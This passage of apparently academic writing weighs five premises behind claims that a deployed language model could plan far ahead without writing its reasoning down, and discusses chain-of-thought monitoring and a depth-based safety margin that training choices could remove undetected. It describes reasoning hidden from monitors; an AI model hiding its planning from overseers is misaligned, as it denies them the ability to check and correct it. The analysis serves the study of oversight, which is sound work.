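Arguing from the theorems that a deployed model can plan far ahead without writing anything down requires five premises, and each is open to an objection.

1. Some setting of a deployed model's weights computes reachability over long paths. The constructions for branching graphs use unmasked attention, whereas deployed language models are causal. Padding can make up for the mask, but it takes an additional copy of the input for every layer.
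2. Training finds such a setting. Saparov and colleagues found search harder to learn on larger graphs, and bigger models did not solve the problem. Xu and colleagues' models failed after a few steps. On the other hand, both studies suggest that a mixture of short and long problems helps, and ordinary text may provide one.
3. The planning problem reaches the model as an explicit graph. Most real plans involve rules, uncertain outcomes or other people's decisions. A model would first have to reduce the problem to a small graph of important states, and the theorems do not cover that step.
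4. Enough tokens are available to hold the search. In a causal model, earlier tokens cannot take account of a question that comes later, and the pass that produces the answer adds only one new token. A table of all pairs is the same for every question, so a model could prepare it while reading, but only at tokens that come after the edges.
5. The result guides the model's behaviour without appearing in its text. One pass produces one token, so a plan with many moves has to be written down or recomputed at each move. Look-ahead depth-first search shows that recomputing is possible. A reader would see each move but not the test behind it. The moves themselves would still be visible, so a monitor could check what the model does even without knowing why.

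A common argument in AI safety, made by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, is that a transformer can do only limited serial computation in one pass, so it must use its chain of thought for tasks that need more, and people can monitor that reasoning. The argument depends on knowing which tasks need serial computation, which is hard to judge. Path doubling, for example, can follow a path in logarithmically many rounds, even though the task looks serial. The argument is much stronger for P-complete problems and for large searches through rule-defined states.

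Xu and colleagues describe their depth ceiling as a safety margin for monitoring. That margin depends on how models are currently trained, because the same small transformer that failed at four steps managed six when its training started from written steps. Developers could therefore remove the margin without changing the architecture, and a measure based only on circuit depth would not detect this.
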